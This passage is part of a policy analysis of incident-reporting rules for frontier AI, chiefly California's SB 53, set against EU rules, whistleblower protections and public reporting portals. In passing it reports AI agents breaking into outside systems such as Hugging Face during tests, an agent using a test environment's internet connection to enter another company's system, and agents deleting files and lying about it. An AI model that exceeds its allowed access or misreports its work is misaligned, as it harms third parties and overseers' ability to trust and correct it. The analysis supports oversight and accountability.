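Cal OES agreed that the law didn't apply. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told state legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI case had not met the threshold. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow added that the state's information about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came from voluntary disclosure.

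Arnold and Llerena object that the law has this backwards, because to judge whether an incident shows greater catastrophic risk, officials need details they would normally get from a report. They also point out that a California report has to contain only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A report limited to these items would leave out what OpenAI had asked the agents to do, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

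The EU code requires much more. Developers must explain the root cause and the chain of events, send updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is injured, so the Hugging Face break-in may well have qualified. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office appears to have announced whether the company filed a report.

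Voluntary disclosure can be incomplete. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

### A company that doesn't look has nothing to report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, but sets no minimum for how hard they have to look. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems from April 2026, but the company found out only when it searched its old test records in late July. Without that search, the 15 days would not have started. With it, the deadline would have fallen in early August if the break-ins had been reportable.

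Counts of reported incidents can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose two developers each have 20 reportable incidents in a year. One searches nearly all its records and finds 18, while the other searches a tenth of its records and finds two. The first must then explain nine times as many incidents to the state, the press and anyone who wants to sue.

SB 53 puts some pressure on large developers to look for critical safety incidents, because they must publish how they identify them and then follow what they published. As with outside evaluations, this also gives them a reason to promise less. They must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on assessments with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to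 do fewer of them or to do them badly.

The most direct remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting. The EU has already passed such a law, under which providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them under Article 72 and report under Article 73. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the California law before asking for a stronger one in August. According to a summary published by Cobo, a cryptocurrency company, one of the requested changes is a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but not the agent in the care company's files.

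Another remedy is to count the reporting deadline from an earlier point. The US car regulator counts from a company's first notice of a crash. A similar rule for AI could count from the first evidence that would make a reasonable engineer suspect an incident. At OpenAI, that might have been the security alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began. But companies would then report many suspicions that turned out to be unfounded.

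Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports for most incidents. Where an immediate full report would interfere with repairs, they favour a quick notice followed by a fuller account. They would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. They would also require reports of events that reveal something unexpected, a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard, even if no harm followed. Regular reports would be more useful if each one also gave the share of records the company had searched, because a report of no incidents means little if the company looked at only 2% of its agents' sessions.

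In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader California bill that would have required yearly outside audits. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener also wrote SB 53, which left out the audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

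The state laws may not survive in their present form. According to CSIS, the Trump administration is campaigning for a light national law that would override them. SB 53 also allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter.

### Voluntary reports and warnings between companies

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an incident but creates no duty to report one. Sidhu and colleagues note that the criteria cover how people were using the system, how much autonomy it had and whether several AI systems were involved. The framework also separates direct causes from contributing factors, such as overreliance on the system. If the care company and the bank both used this framework, an analyst could compare their reports fairly easily.

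Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have proposed requiring companies to report incidents of any severity, including near misses, and letting members of the public submit reports voluntarily. A company would therefore have to report the 400 deleted files even though nobody was hurt.

Such a broad duty could easily produce more reports than officials can read. If people gave agents ten million tasks a day and one in 10,000 went wrong in a reportable way, officials would receive 1,000 reports a day. At half an hour each, reading them would take more than 60 full-time staff. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge this burden but also describe the argument that it is worth accepting because harms that look trivial one at a time can be serious in total. A sensible compromise would be to require full reports of serious incidents and only a few standard fields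 for the rest, which software could sort.

Companies can also warn each other directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum appears to have published little about what its members have shared. Smaller developers, and customers such as the care company, are not part of it.

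OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A confidential report to California might not have had this effect. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list other developers as recipients. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn companies that may be vulnerable. They also suggest sharing information with allies, which the EU's AI Act permits if the countries agree to keep it confidential.

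### What aviation-style protection would change

Pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. California's SB 53 has no equivalent for AI developers. It exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, but it doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that sent it.

Suppose an engineer accidentally connects a test environment to the internet, and an agent uses the connection to enter another company's system but does no damage. Under aviation-style rules, the engineer or the company could promptly report the incident to an office with no power to punish them. The office would remove the names and warn other developers to check their test environments. The protection for those who report would not cover crimes or injuries, and the state could still punish a company that hid the incident.

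This would probably bring in more reports of near misses, which none of the four sets of rules collects systematically. It would do less to bring in reports of serious incidents, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has more to fear from lawsuits and bad publicity than from a $1 million fine. To make much difference to serious incidents, the law would also have to limit the use of reports in court, which could make it harder for victims to get compensation. Investigators could keep the company's written analysis out of court but leave the underlying logs available to victims.

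Like the bank clerk, engineers would also need protection from their own employers.

### Staff who report

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the disclosure contributed to an employee's dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported.

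This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A customer-support worker who notices that AI agents keep deleting files and lying about it would probably not qualify. But "illusion" is a little strong because, as Kodama and Chen point out, California's general employment law protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of a law. The support worker would still have little protection for reporting something dangerous but legal.

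New York's act has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts come under EU law have had enforceable protection when they report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an online tool for these reports.

Employees with security clearances have a harder time reporting concerns. Giving classified information to California's attorney general could be a crime. They can usually take a concern to an inspector general or, by set procedures, to the intelligence committees in Congress. SB 53 protects disclosures to federal authorities, so it might stop a developer from firing an employee who did this. But SB 53 doesn't count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk, so many concerns about military use would not qualify. As a state law, it also can't stop the federal government from withdrawing a clearance the employee needs for the job.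 Federal rules forbid withdrawing a clearance to punish lawful whistleblowing, but courts seldom overrule clearance decisions.

These channels are also a poor fit for ordinary faults. A logistics officer whose model misreads dates has no wrongdoing to expose and mainly needs a short form that goes to someone who can fix the model.

### Reports from the public

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California through the online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are confidential. By law, officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

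A report from the public must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A manager at the care company would struggle to explain this even if a client had died, because only the developer may know whether the model was out of control. The portal is the wrong place to report the original case, which involved 400 deleted files and no injury.

People could use a second, simpler form to report what the AI system did, what they had expected and whether anyone was hurt. Officials could then look for similar reports and ask the developer about them. Many complaints would have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so a consumer-protection agency might run this reporting system better than an emergency office.

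### What the duties have produced so far

No official count of incident reports is public. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether the California portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave no number. According to Mission Local, Bauer-Kahan also said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

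Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* confirms that the first official summary is due on 1 January 2027. It will give the legislature and the governor combined, anonymised details of the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The attorney general must begin similar yearly summaries of employees' reports on the same date.

A total of zero reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because developers might have missed incidents or decided that what they found didn't meet the definition. California could help by also publishing how many reports it received that fell outside the definition, and how developers discovered the events.

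California also shows little sign of enforcing SB 53. It does not appear to have fined anyone under the law, though Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In February, it alleged that the company had released a model without safeguards that its safety framework required (Fortune, 2026). In September, it alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

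Both accusations concern promises that anyone can check against what the company has published. An outsider would find it much harder to accuse a developer of failing to report an incident, because the reports are confidential and people outside the company may not know about the incident.
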